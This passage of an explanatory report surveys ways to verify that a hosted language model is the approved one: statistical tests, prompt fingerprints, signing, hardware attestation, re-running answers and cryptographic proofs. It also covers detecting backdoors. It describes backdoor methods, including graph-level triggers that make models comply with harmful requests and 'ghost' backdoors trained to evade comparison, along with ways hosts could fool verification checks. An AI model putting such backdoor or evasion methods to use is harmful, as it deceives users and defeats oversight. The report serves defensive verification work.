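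*DiFR* (2025) checks a host's tokens against a trusted copy of the model that uses the same seed. It detected 4-bit quantization within 300 output tokens with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered output looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen intact one. A second version compares compressed records of the model's internal values and reached the same accuracy with two tokens, but the host has to produce those records. DiFR needs far less output than the two-sample test, which used 250 answers, mostly because sharing the seed removes nearly all the randomness that a test would otherwise have to average out.

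### Fingerprints for language models

An owner with the weights can also look for prompts whose outputs change strongly when the weights change slightly. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the sensitive samples used for classifiers to language models. The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of numbers from the layer before it by a set of weights, so larger numbers magnify the effect of any change to those weights. The method therefore searches for prompts that make these numbers as large as possible.

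Because a model's answers can vary randomly, the owner records the 50 most probable first tokens for each prompt. A trusted third party stores the prompts and lists. If a service's answer begins with a token outside the prompt's list, the check reports tampering. An intact model whose top-k setting is 50 or less should never begin with such a token, apart from rounding effects near the end of the list.

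Bai and colleagues altered five models with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion weights by fine-tuning them, adding backdoors, and quantizing them to 4 and 8 bits. A single prompt detected between 43.4 and 100 percent of the altered models, depending on the model and the change, and five prompts detected at least 99.2 percent. Choosing prompts with very different internal representations improved detection. For one backdoor, two such prompts had a detection rate of 88.2 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for two random prompts.

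The check produced no false positives when the host's settings excluded everything outside the recorded list. With a looser setting that allowed 100 tokens, the false positive rate was 11.2 percent for one prompt and 2.8 percent for five. The lower rate for five prompts is hard to explain, because the check reports tampering if the result for any prompt indicates it. Since the first of the five was chosen at random, five prompts should produce at least as many false positives as one.

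Checking a service this way takes only a few short requests, but generating the prompts is slow. One prompt for Llama-3 8B took about 300 seconds on two GPUs, so generating the experiment's 2,500 candidates one after another would take almost nine days. The prompts are also mostly gibberish, and making them look more natural reduced the single-prompt detection rate to 27.6 percent, so a host that answers selectively is a problem here too.

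*RESF* (Hu, Bai et al., 2025) describes a check meant to distinguish altered weights from a changed temperature. Changing the temperature doesn't change which answers are more likely than others, so it can't turn probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent for "Yes", "Sure" and "No" into 60, 10 and 30. The check sends the same question up to 100 times. From the 30th answer on, it estimates the temperature that best fits the answers and tests whether the remaining mismatch is too large to be due to chance.

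The check also reports tampering if a token from outside the recorded list appears too early. If an intact model produces such a token once in 10,000 answers, the chance of seeing one in the first 100 answers is about 1 percent.

Hu and colleagues detected 32 to 89 percent of the fine-tuned, backdoored and quantized models with one prompt, and at least 96 percent with five. Five prompts also detected a poisoned model 98.8 percent of the time after only ten training steps. Intact models failed the test at most 1.5 percent of the time under the recorded settings. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased one model's false positive rate to 2.1 percent, because a higher temperature makes unlisted tokens more common. Handling temperature requires up to 500 queries for five prompts, compared with five queries for *ESF*.

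### The choice of questions

*Trust from afar*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measured how many questions an auditor needs to recognise altered versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Some versions were fine-tuned, compressed or backdoored, and others adapted their behaviour to the question. How easily the auditor could detect a version depended mainly on the kind of question and much less on the kind of alteration.

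One service that switched between models passed every test made of repeated tokens, but a single test that mixed different kinds of question exposed it. A backdoored model passed every ordinary set of questions, but one question designed with the trigger in mind revealed it. Auditors seldom know the trigger, so this second result is encouraging mainly for known kinds of backdoor.

The experiments by Gao and colleagues partly support this conclusion. Their test detected Llama-3 8B's 8-bit version 11 percent of the time with English Wikipedia prompts and 100 percent of the time with French ones. But detection also depended on the alteration, since the test detected a watermark 98 percent of the time with the same English prompts. An auditor would benefit from mixing languages and tasks, because nobody knows beforehand which prompts will reveal a given change.

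*Trust from afar* also concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out that the host switched models during an audit. It therefore proposes adding a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would tie each answer to a particular model.

### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three faults in the software and servers that run the model. By the company's account, nobody had tampered with anything, and it denied ever lowering quality because of demand.

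The first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8 percent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share of misdirected requests, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected.

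The second fault, introduced on 25 August, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and obvious errors appeared in computer code.

The third came from rounding. Anthropic's software calculated token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Different parts of the system could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared. Engineers had worked around this in December 2024. Removing the workaround in August exposed a deeper fault in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether this happened depended on how many requests were processed together and even on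 whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's own tests missed the problems with Claude's output quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the incident as resolved on 17 September.

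An operator running a two-sample test would have needed answers saved before 5 August, since Claude's weights are not public. During the first weeks, the test would almost certainly have found nothing. With 0.8 percent of requests going to the wrong servers, about two of the test's 250 requests would have been affected, and the MMD would have been less than 0.01 percent of its value for a complete switch. In the worst hour, about 40 of the 250 would have been affected, but the MMD would still have been 2.6 percent of that value.

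The routing would also have made the calculation unreliable, because once a request had reached a wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go to the same one. An operator who sent all the test questions in one conversation might have got nearly all good answers or nearly all bad ones, and two operators testing at the same time could have reached opposite conclusions. Starting a new conversation for each question would have reduced this problem.

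For the second fault, simply counting foreign characters in English answers would probably have worked better than the MMD, because the intact model almost never produces them. A check on log probabilities might have missed the third fault, which affected token selection. That step happens after the model calculates the probabilities, so the reported values could have looked normal even when the chosen tokens were wrong.

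A positive result would have been useful mainly for showing about when the model's behaviour changed. Anthropic saw complaints increase on 29 August but did not connect them with the change it had made that day. Daily tests by customers could have helped narrow down which change was responsible, but could not have shown whether the cause was a fault, a new version or a deliberate saving. An operator who tests daily at a false positive rate of 5 percent would also get a false alarm about every 20 days on average.

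### What a difference establishes

If a two-sample test rejects the hypothesis of equality, the two sets of answers probably came from different distributions for the prompts, settings and dates tested. Possible explanations include altered weights, but also a different temperature, a hidden system prompt, a watermark or a server fault.

A mismatch may also come from the auditor's own mistake. Language model software wraps each question in a template before passing it to the model, and the standard template for Llama-3.1 included the current date. Gao and colleagues noticed from the number of tokens billed that the APIs were not using it, so they changed their reference to match. Otherwise, they might have accused honest hosts because of an extra line of text in their own reference.

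Two services can report the same model name and version number but behave differently. *The name is not the model*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes sending the same 100 harmful requests to Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview by two routes. Graders judged the answers harmful for 57 percent of the requests on one route and 12 percent on the other. The gap remained when both routes reported the same version number. It is too large to be due to chance, and it matters to anyone relying on the model to refuse such requests. But different safety filters or hidden instructions could produce it even if both routes used the same weights.

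An auditor can narrow the cause by repeating the comparison with other references. If the insurer's service differs from Llama-3 8B at 16 bits but not from a 4-bit copy, quantization becomes the leading explanation. It is not certain, because the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference from the 4-bit copy. The insurer can also test several temperatures and ask the host what it changed and when.

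Even identifying the cause with certainty would not show that anyone had tampered with the model, because tampering means an unauthorised change. Two hosts could run identical 4-bit copies, one with its customers' agreement and the other in secret. Their answers would have the same distribution, so a tester would have to read the contracts to tell which change was authorised.

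## Signatures, trusted hardware and proofs of computation

Test questions cannot rule out a host that answers them with the approved model and sends all other requests to a cheaper one. To rule this out, the verifier needs evidence tied to the model itself. Signatures authenticate the model's files, trusted hardware attests to the machine that loads them, and cryptographic proofs can verify the computation behind a particular answer. The guarantees get stronger in that order, but the strongest still require a lot of computation.

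### Signing the files

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, its digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, which programs usually display as 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same digest. A verifier can therefore check a 100-gigabyte copy of a model by comparing 64 characters. Unlike a set of test questions, this comparison covers every weight.

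A digest alone does not show where a file came from. An intruder who replaces the model on a download page can also replace the digest printed beside it. To guard against this, the producer signs the digest with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can make one.

Most models consist of several files, such as the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing them together. The producer's software computes a digest for each file, lists the digests in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model files stay unchanged. The chip maker NVIDIA uses this format to sign each version of its models.

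Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the process on Granite, a small language model from IBM. The check succeeds at first but fails after the configuration file is deleted, even though the weights haven't changed. Signing each file separately would be weaker because, as Red Hat explains, people could then mix files from different versions and every signature would still be valid. If token number 500 meant "yes" in one version and "no" in another, combining the old tokenizer with the new weights could reverse an answer.

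The verifier also has to know whose signature to expect. In one method Red Hat describes, the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate linking that identity to the signature, and a public log records the event. A producer that watches the log can notice if somebody signs a model in its name. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, recommends that producers publish signed claims about their models, and that users first decide whether they trust the party making the claims.

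A signature on an old version of a model usually stays valid after the producer finds a flaw in that version. An intruder could replace the current model with last year's and still pass the signature check. The verifier should therefore compare the digests with those of the version the operator approved.

Signing would also fill a gap in Nokia's design. If the producer signed the encrypted container and the baseline together, the phone company could check both before running anything. It would not need to decrypt the container, because it could check a digest of the encrypted file instead.

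### Why the weights alone are not enough

A model also needs a computation graph, which specifies the operations to perform on the weights and their order. Some file formats store the graph along with the weights, including ONNX, which companies use to move models between different kinds of software.

Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, put a backdoor into the graphs of two small language models, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, without retraining them or changing their learned weights. The original models refused every harmful request in the test, but the altered models complied 62 and 70 percent of the time when a request contained the trigger phrase. Without the trigger, their answers looked normal. The backdoor slowed responses by about 1.2 percent, or 5 milliseconds on a normal response time of 400, so comparing response times against a baseline would probably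 not reveal it.

A verifier who hashed only the weights would miss a change to the graph. Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing or signing the whole graph, keeping a public register of digests for trusted models, and automatically comparing each deployed graph with a stored copy. An OpenSSF signature covers the graph if the graph is in a file listed in the manifest, because the manifest contains a digest of each complete file.

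Engineers often optimise a graph for their own hardware after downloading it. This changes the digest, so the producer's signature no longer matches. Optimising can also damage a model. Schulz and colleagues cite an earlier study of more than 500 models in which nearly 30 percent of the classification networks changed in accuracy after optimisation. The operator should check the producer's signature before optimising the model, then test the result and sign the version it will use.

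A language model's system prompt needs the same protection, but it is often stored in a separate part of the service, outside the producer's signed files. The operator can add the prompt to its own manifest and configure the service to reject any prompt without a valid signature. Requiring a second employee to approve each signature would also prevent one person from changing the prompt alone, which xAI said an employee did with Grok in February 2025.

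All of this works when the verifier has the files, but it is much less useful to the insurance company that rents Llama-3 8B from a cloud host. If the insurer asks for the model's digest, a dishonest host can copy the correct one from a public page while running a different model.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, which isolates the program and its memory from the rest of the machine. Even the host's operating system is supposed to be unable to read or change what happens inside. The chip signs reports about the environment with a secret key it holds. In the terms of RFC 9334, the hardware measures the target environment instead of the host doing so.

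The measurement starts when the machine does. Before each piece of software starts, the previous one computes its digest and adds it to a running record:

new record = H(old record, digest of the next piece),

where H is the hash function. Each value depends on everything that came before it. If somebody alters the second of ten programs, the final value will be different, and no later program can practically restore the expected one. The final value is called the measurement. It can cover the model too if the software hashes the weights as it loads them.

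The verifier then sends the machine a fresh random number, and the hardware signs a report containing that number and the measurement. Without the random number, a host could start the approved software once, save the report, and keep presenting it after switching to other software. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the reference value for the approved software.

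The producer can also make access to the model depend on the result. The Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE released in September 2026, keeps the weights encrypted until the machine passes the check. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describe the exchange:

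1. The model's builder and the party that runs the key service sign a manifest. It identifies the weights, the approved software measurements and the hardware evidence the server must provide.
2. The server that wants to run the model asks the key service for a challenge, a random number that it can use only once.
3. The server's processor, and its graphics processor if the manifest requires this, produce signed evidence containing the challenge, the measurement and a temporary public key.
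4. The key service checks the signatures and certificates, makes sure that nobody has revoked them, and compares the measurement with the approved ones.
5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the model's key so that only the server with the matching temporary private key can read it. Otherwise it refuses.

The temporary key protects against a machine that forwards another machine's valid evidence. The forwarding machine would receive a message it couldn't read.

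A similar exchange could close two gaps in Nokia's design. It would prevent the phone company from copying the decrypted weights, provided the approved software could not export them, and it would prevent an outsider from getting the key by posing as the verifier.

The public evidence for the Weight Custody Manifest is still limited. In a local run described by the Agentic AI Foundation, the key service released a key for the approved measurement and refused one for a changed measurement. But the run used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and loaded no model. Pogorelec notes that the standard's 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on graphics processors. OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on servers with AMD and Intel processors. The public tests show that the rules work as written, but a company would still have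 to test the protection on its own hardware.

The insurer also needs attestation to link the answers to the approved machine, because a host could attest one server and use another to answer questions. To prevent this, the approved software can create a key pair inside the trusted environment and include the public key in the signed report. The insurer encrypts its questions with that key, so only the attested software can read them, and the software signs each answer before sending it back.

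### What attestation leaves to trust

Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, points out in an Agentic AI Foundation article that an approved measurement identifies software without showing that it is safe. If the approved program has a function that exports the weights, the attested copy has it too. Somebody still has to review the program before adding its measurement to the approved list.

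Attestation also moves trust from the host to the chip maker. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that customers then depend on the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to leaking secrets. Attestation requires particular graphics processors, and Song notes that it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

Researchers have also shown physical attacks on trusted hardware. An attacker who extracts a signing key from a chip can sign false reports that a verifier cannot distinguish from real ones. Revoking the key helps only after somebody discovers the theft. The risk is greatest when the suspect is the host, which has physical access to the machines, and lower when a phone company suspects its supplier but keeps the servers in its own locked rooms.

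A start-up measurement also covers only one moment, so it cannot reveal whether an attack like GPUHammer has flipped bits in the weights after loading. Error-correcting memory repairs many of these faults, though it somewhat reduces speed or capacity. It does not protect against a program that is allowed to write to the weights, such as the malicious library in Stealthium's demonstration.

The Weight Custody Manifest requires a server to renew its authorisation regularly or else stop serving the model and erase the key. This limits how long the server can continue after its approval is withdrawn. However, renewal will not reveal a flipped bit if the server only presents its start-up measurement again. To detect one, the server would have to hash the weights in memory again, for example with the method of Spoczynski and Melara. With an hourly check, an altered model could still run for up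 to an hour, and a change reversed before the next check would go undetected.

### Re-running a sample of answers

A verifier with a trusted copy of the model can check individual answers by running the same requests again. It doesn't need to repeat all of them. Suppose the insurer picks 1 percent of its answers at random, after receiving them, and sends them to the verifier. If the host has used a substitute for k answers, the probability that the sample includes at least one is

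1 − 0.99^k.

This is 95 percent for 300 substituted answers, whether the insurer received 1,000 answers or a million. Recognising test questions doesn't help the host, because the insurer checks its ordinary traffic.

This calculation assumes that the verifier recognises every substituted answer, which is difficult because computers round their results differently. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same model produces slightly different scores for its next token on NVIDIA's A100 and H100 chips, so the verifier has to allow for such differences. If its own copy of the model gives two tokens scores of 4.001 and 4.000, it should accept either one at temperature 0. If the scores are 4.0 and 2.5 and the host returned the second token, rounding is an unlikely explanation.

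The differences are partly systematic, because the same study could identify the software and hardware behind a model from its questions and answers alone. The experiments covered four inference engines (the programs that run language models), six ways of computing one of the model's main operations, and three hardware devices. A verifier that used the same software and hardware as the host could probably set a narrower tolerance and so better detect small changes, such as a switch to 8-bit weights.

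At higher temperatures, the verifier also needs the random seed, as in the *DiFR* method. It needs the complete context as well, including any hidden system prompt. This is feasible for the insurer, whose model has public weights. But Song points out that customers of closed models have neither the weights nor the hidden context, so they would need a verifier that the producer trusts with both.

### Records of activations

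The host can make re-running a more sensitive test by recording some of the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another. The full set is far too large to send, so the host sends a compact record. In TOPLOC (2025), for example, the host hashes selected features of the activations. A verifier with the model recomputes those features and checks whether they approximately match.

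*DiFR* creates its activation record by multiplying the activations by random directions. Suppose one layer outputs the numbers 3, −1, 2 and 4, and the random direction is 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying the pairs and adding the products gives 2. If an altered model outputs 3.4 instead of 3, the sum is 2.2. The verifier can detect this change if ordinary rounding moves the sum by only about 0.01. One direction can miss changes that cancel each other out, so the record uses several. *DiFR* matched the detection performance of earlier activation records with 25 to 75 percent less data.

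Activation records do not show how the host chose its tokens. A host could write an answer with a cheap model and then run the approved model once over the finished text to obtain genuine activations, which Song calls laundering. This can still save money because processing a finished text is much faster than generating it token by token. To catch laundering, the verifier also has to check whether the approved model would have chosen those tokens. If it would have, the host has done nothing wrong, since some honest providers speed up their service by letting a small model propose tokens and a large one check them.

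### Opening a random path

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) developed a check that doesn't require the verifier to run the model or hold all its weights. It begins with a commitment, a short digest that fixes all the approved weights.

The commitment uses a Merkle tree. A program hashes each number, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one digest remains. The owner can later reveal any single number along with the few hashes needed to recompute the digest from it, about 20 for a list of a million numbers. If the owner changes the number, the recomputed digest will not match the original.

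When the host answers a question, it commits to all the activations in the same way. Only then does the verifier send a random challenge, which selects one of the model's outputs. The host has to reveal that output's activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights between them. The verifier checks that

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i),

where a_j is the activation of node j, w_ij is the weight on the connection from node i, and φ is a fixed function. If the incoming activations are 4, 1 and 0.5, the weights are 0.5, −1 and 2, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the result must be 2. A host that reported 3 would fail. The verifier then picks one of the incoming nodes at random and checks it in the same way, continuing back to the input.

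Checking unconnected nodes at random would work less well than checking a path. In the experiments, two models often had nearly the same activations in their early layers, so a check there would probably pass even if the wrong model were running. A path always includes the later layers, and it ends at the question, which the customer already knows.

Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with Meta's fine-tuned chat version, whose weights differed by only about 5 percent on average. In tests with 25 texts, the average gap between the claimed activations and those the approved weights required was 0.013 in the first block of layers and 0.267 in the last. They also tried three ways of forging activations to match an incorrect answer. None succeeded in millions of path checks, although they acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. These results don't show how well the method detects quantization,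 because a quantized copy might be closer to the original than a fine-tuned one.

The protocol took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a computation by Llama-2-7B, while an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388.3 seconds to produce a full proof. The path proof is about 3.4 megabytes and takes 12.44 milliseconds to check.

This speed comes with a much weaker guarantee. If a host changes one node in a layer of N nodes, a single random path has at most a 1/N chance of including it. For a layer of 4,096 nodes, that is 0.024 percent, and a 95 percent chance of detection would take about 12,300 independent paths. Replacing the whole model changes many nodes, so it is far easier to detect. Every proof also reveals some of the host's weights, so the current version does not suit a closed model.

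Anchuri and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which two servers answer the same question and at least one is honest. If their answers differ, a referee repeatedly halves the computation to find the first step on which they disagree. This takes about 20 rounds for a million steps, and the referee then has to check only that step. The method fails if both servers belong to the same dishonest provider.

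### Proofs of the whole computation

A full cryptographic proof covers every step of the computation, yet checking it can take far less work than repeating the computation. Many proof systems turn the model's arithmetic into claims about polynomials and test those claims at random points. This works because two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at no more than three points. If a host falsely claims that two such polynomials are identical, a test at one point chosen at random from 2 billion will miss the false claim at most about 1.5 times in a billion.

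The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. If the prime were 17, for example, 35 and 1 would count as the same number, and a host could claim that 5 × 7 equals 1. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by limiting every quantity so that both sides of each equation stay below the prime, which is about 2.1 billion.

Sable proves that a committed model produced a given reply from a given prompt. The proof covers every token, the random choices and the decision to stop. One graphics processor took 92.5 seconds to prove a sequence of 4,096 tokens for Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Across the three models tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The chance of a false proof passing is at most 2^−103, or about one in 10^31, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

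Anyone can compute Sable's commitment from the public weights, so a system like this would suit the insurer. The system is not zero-knowledge, so its proofs reveal more about the computation than that it was correct. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model.

A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system that the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion for each token. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on a single H100.

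Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a provider using FlashProve spends 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that this commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Per graphics processor, proving takes about 72 times as long as running the model normally, and 94 times as long at the heaviest load.

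Anthropic proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The slower of FlashProve's two verifiers is also written in Lean, and a proof shows that it accepts only statements the security theorem covers. However, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and all the running code match exactly. It tested the faster verifier against the Lean one, and the two agreed on every test proof.

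Proofs also differ in how much of the answer they cover. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most probable one after the given text. An optional setting checks every token in a stored reply, but by a looser rule. Solberg points out that FlashProve does not check random sampling, and that a reply the host cut short passes as a shorter reply. Solberg built a competing system, but the two systems do differ in what they prove, and the differences would matter to a customer.

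### Exact numbers and ordinary service

Sable and FlashProve both prove the computation of an integer version of the model, because rounding makes ordinary floating-point results vary. The integer version is a slightly different model. At temperature 0, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the usual 16-bit version at 13.7 percent of positions. FlashProve's version differed from its 16-bit model at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of text and 9.4 percent in another.

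These differences do not necessarily make the answers worse. On two Qwen3 models, Sable's integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the 16-bit ones on a general knowledge test and a set of school mathematics problems. But once two versions produce different words, the rest of their answers can diverge. A host that wants to prove its answers later therefore has to serve the integer version rather than the ordinary one, and the operator should test and approve that version.

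Song's FlashProve-Next, which is separate from Anthropic's project, lets the provider keep serving the ordinary model. The provider records the model's floating-point computation and proves that randomly chosen blocks of it are correct within a rounding tolerance. In calibration tests on five models, the tolerance caused no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations and 1.96 million rows of other operations.

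If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k random samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)^k. The provider can also repeat its commitment until the samples miss the errors, so Song assumes up to 2^64 attempts. If half the computation is wrong, 105 samples reduce the chance that any of those attempts succeeds to 2^−41. The system samples three parts of the process separately, which takes 315 samples in all.

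Under the default guarantee, a provider could leave just under half of the computation undone, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song argues that common ways of saving money, such as using a cheaper model for the whole response, affect much more than half. Reducing the limit to 10 percent takes 2,073 samples and makes proofs about 6.6 times as expensive. Song also estimates that one evasion method designed against these checks could skip about 70 percent of the work of reading a prompt while only about 4 percent counted as wrong. Its effect on answer quality is unknown.

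Other sampled proofs have been used on larger models. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tests selected layers and reports one run on Llama-2-70B. Most of its timings come from single runs, so they are only a rough guide to how long the method takes.

### The methods compared

The table compares the evidence available for a single answer. The figures come from different hardware and models, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

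| Method | Largest model tested | Producing the evidence | Checking it | Errors and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running with a shared seed (*DiFR*) | Limited by what the verifier can run | The host shares its seed | Run the model again on the answer | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens |
| Activation records (*DiFR*) | Limited by what the verifier can run | The host sends a compact record | Run the model again on the answer | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights with 2 tokens; token choice unchecked |
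| Random path (Anchuri and colleagues) | 7 billion weights | 5.8 ms to commit | 3.4 MB, 12.44 ms | At most a 1/N chance of finding one altered node |
| Sampled proof (Song) | 0.6 billion weights for a measured full run | 450 s | 8 MiB, 10 ms | Accepts just under half the computation being wrong by default |
| Exact proof (Solberg) | 32 billion weights | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB, 19 s | A false proof passes with probability at most 2^−103; not zero-knowledge |
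| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | 400 billion weights | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens when working in batches | 18.78 MB, 17 s | Checks one token by default; sampling unchecked |

For an open-weight model, re-running a sample of answers is the obvious first check, because the verifier can use the same weights as the host and checking 1 percent of answers adds only roughly 1 percent to the computation. A full proof makes more sense when the weights are secret or when many people need to check the same answer without trusting one verifier. Even then, proving every answer would take too much computation. At 72 times the normal amount per answer, proving just 1 percent of requests would add about 72 percent to the provider's GPU use.

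After testing a closed model for safety, an outside evaluator could also use such proofs to confirm that the provider was serving the same weights to the public. Anthropic lists this among the uses of FlashProve, which it describes as intermediate progress.

The proof also has to cover the prompt. If it covers only the weights, a host could add a hidden system prompt and still prove that the approved weights produced the answer. Sable includes the whole prompt in the statement it proves, so a customer would see any added text. FlashProve-Next includes hidden prompts in the provider's commitment, which keeps them secret but makes any change detectable.

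### An approved model can still be faulty

Every method here compares what ran with what somebody approved, so if the approved model was already bad, the signature will still be valid, the measurement will still match, and the proof will still pass.

Software can carry a valid digital signature and still contain malicious code, as the software that customers received in the SolarWinds attack did. HiddenLayer, a security company, notes that the code went undetected for months, partly because of the signature. The company recommends scanning models as well as signing them. It has a commercial reason to do so because it sells a scanning tool, but the example supports its argument.

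The same could happen with the cell-load model if its producer had trained a backdoor into it. When the trigger appeared, a cryptographic proof would confirm that the approved weights had produced the false forecast. The verifier would have to examine the model itself to find the backdoor.

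## Examining the opened model

Once the verifier has the key, it can decrypt the model, read every weight and run the model on any input. How much this reveals depends mainly on whether the verifier also has a clean reference copy, because looking for differences between two copies is much easier than deciding whether a single set of weights looks wrong.

### Comparing the model with a clean copy

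The verifier starts by comparing the digests of the two copies. If they match, the stored weights are identical, so the cause must be something else, such as the inputs, the surrounding software or the running model's memory. If they differ, the verifier compares the computation graphs and then subtracts one set of weights from the other.

The pattern of differences often indicates the cause. Quantization changes almost every weight, but only slightly. If the smaller format stores values in steps of 0.01, a weight of 0.437 becomes 0.44, and no weight changes by more than 0.005. Pruning sets many small weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged. A flipped bit changes one weight. A rank-one edit changes one matrix, and every row of the difference is a multiple of the same list of numbers.

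Fine-tuning is harder to interpret because it changes many weights by irregular amounts, whether or not the new training data were poisoned. Companies often fine-tune a language model by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the original ones. In *ServeGuard*, Dahlem and Vieira (2026) looked for backdoors that use internal signals a safety monitor cannot detect. Adapters without backdoors also used those signals, and none of the statistics tested distinguished them from adapters with backdoors.

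The verifier also has to test whether the differences explain the reported behaviour. Suppose 40 weights in the cell-load model differ from those in the clean copy. The verifier runs the recorded airport inputs through both copies. If the clean copy forecasts 60 and the suspect copy forecasts 20, the changed weights caused the drop, and the verifier can restore them one layer at a time to find which ones are responsible. If both copies forecast 20, somebody did change the model, but drift is a better explanation for the low forecasts.

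A backdoored model may behave almost exactly like the clean one on ordinary inputs. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained "ghost" backdoors by penalising the model for departing from the clean copy's internal values and outputs when the trigger was absent. In runs where training did not damage the whole model, backdoors that made answers negative took effect about 68 percent of the time with the trigger and about 3 percent without it. The method worked badly for backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests, cutting their average success rate from about 39 to 9 percent. Subtracting the clean copy's weights from those of a ghost-backdoored model would still show that the model had been changed.

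The comparison finds nothing if the producer planted the backdoor before approval, so the verifier then has to examine the model on its own.

### Reconstructing a trigger

The monitoring data are a good place to start because, if the backdoor has already been active, the trigger is probably somewhere in the recorded inputs. The verifier can take an input that produced a strange forecast, change one value at a time, and see which change brings the forecast back to normal. If the backdoor has never been active, the verifier has to search for the trigger without a recorded example.

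*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced an influential way to look for shortcuts in image classifiers. Normally, much of a picture has to change before a classifier mistakes it for a stop sign. If adding a small white square to any picture has that effect, the model contains a shortcut. The method looks for a class that the model can be made to assign to any picture with an unusually small change.

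For each class y, the program searches for a patch that it can place on any picture x. The patch has a pattern Δ, which gives its colours, and a mask m, which specifies how strongly the patch covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ.

The program chooses m and Δ to minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ × |m|

over a set of clean pictures. Here f is the classifier, and ℓ is a measure of error that is large when the classifier does not choose y. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so it measures the size of the patch. The number λ sets how much a small patch matters compared with a successful one. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the patch moves more than 99 percent of the pictures into class y.

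After repeating this for every class, the program checks whether one patch is much smaller than the others. Suppose the patches for five classes have sizes 20, 90, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 100. The distances from the median are 80, 10, 0, 5 and 10, and their median is 10. The program multiplies this by 1.4826, a standard correction, to get 14.8. The smallest patch therefore has an anomaly index of 80 / 14.8, or 5.4. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor if a small patch has an index above 2.

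Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces, along with clean versions. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. However, in one face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the method flagged 23 harmless classes as well as the right one. The full search of that model took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours when it stopped early on unpromising classes.

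The reconstructed patches all worked as triggers, but some looked nothing like the attacker's. For one backdoored face recogniser, the reconstructed patch was less than a tenth of the original's size and in a different place. A verifier can therefore detect a backdoor without learning which trigger the attacker uses.

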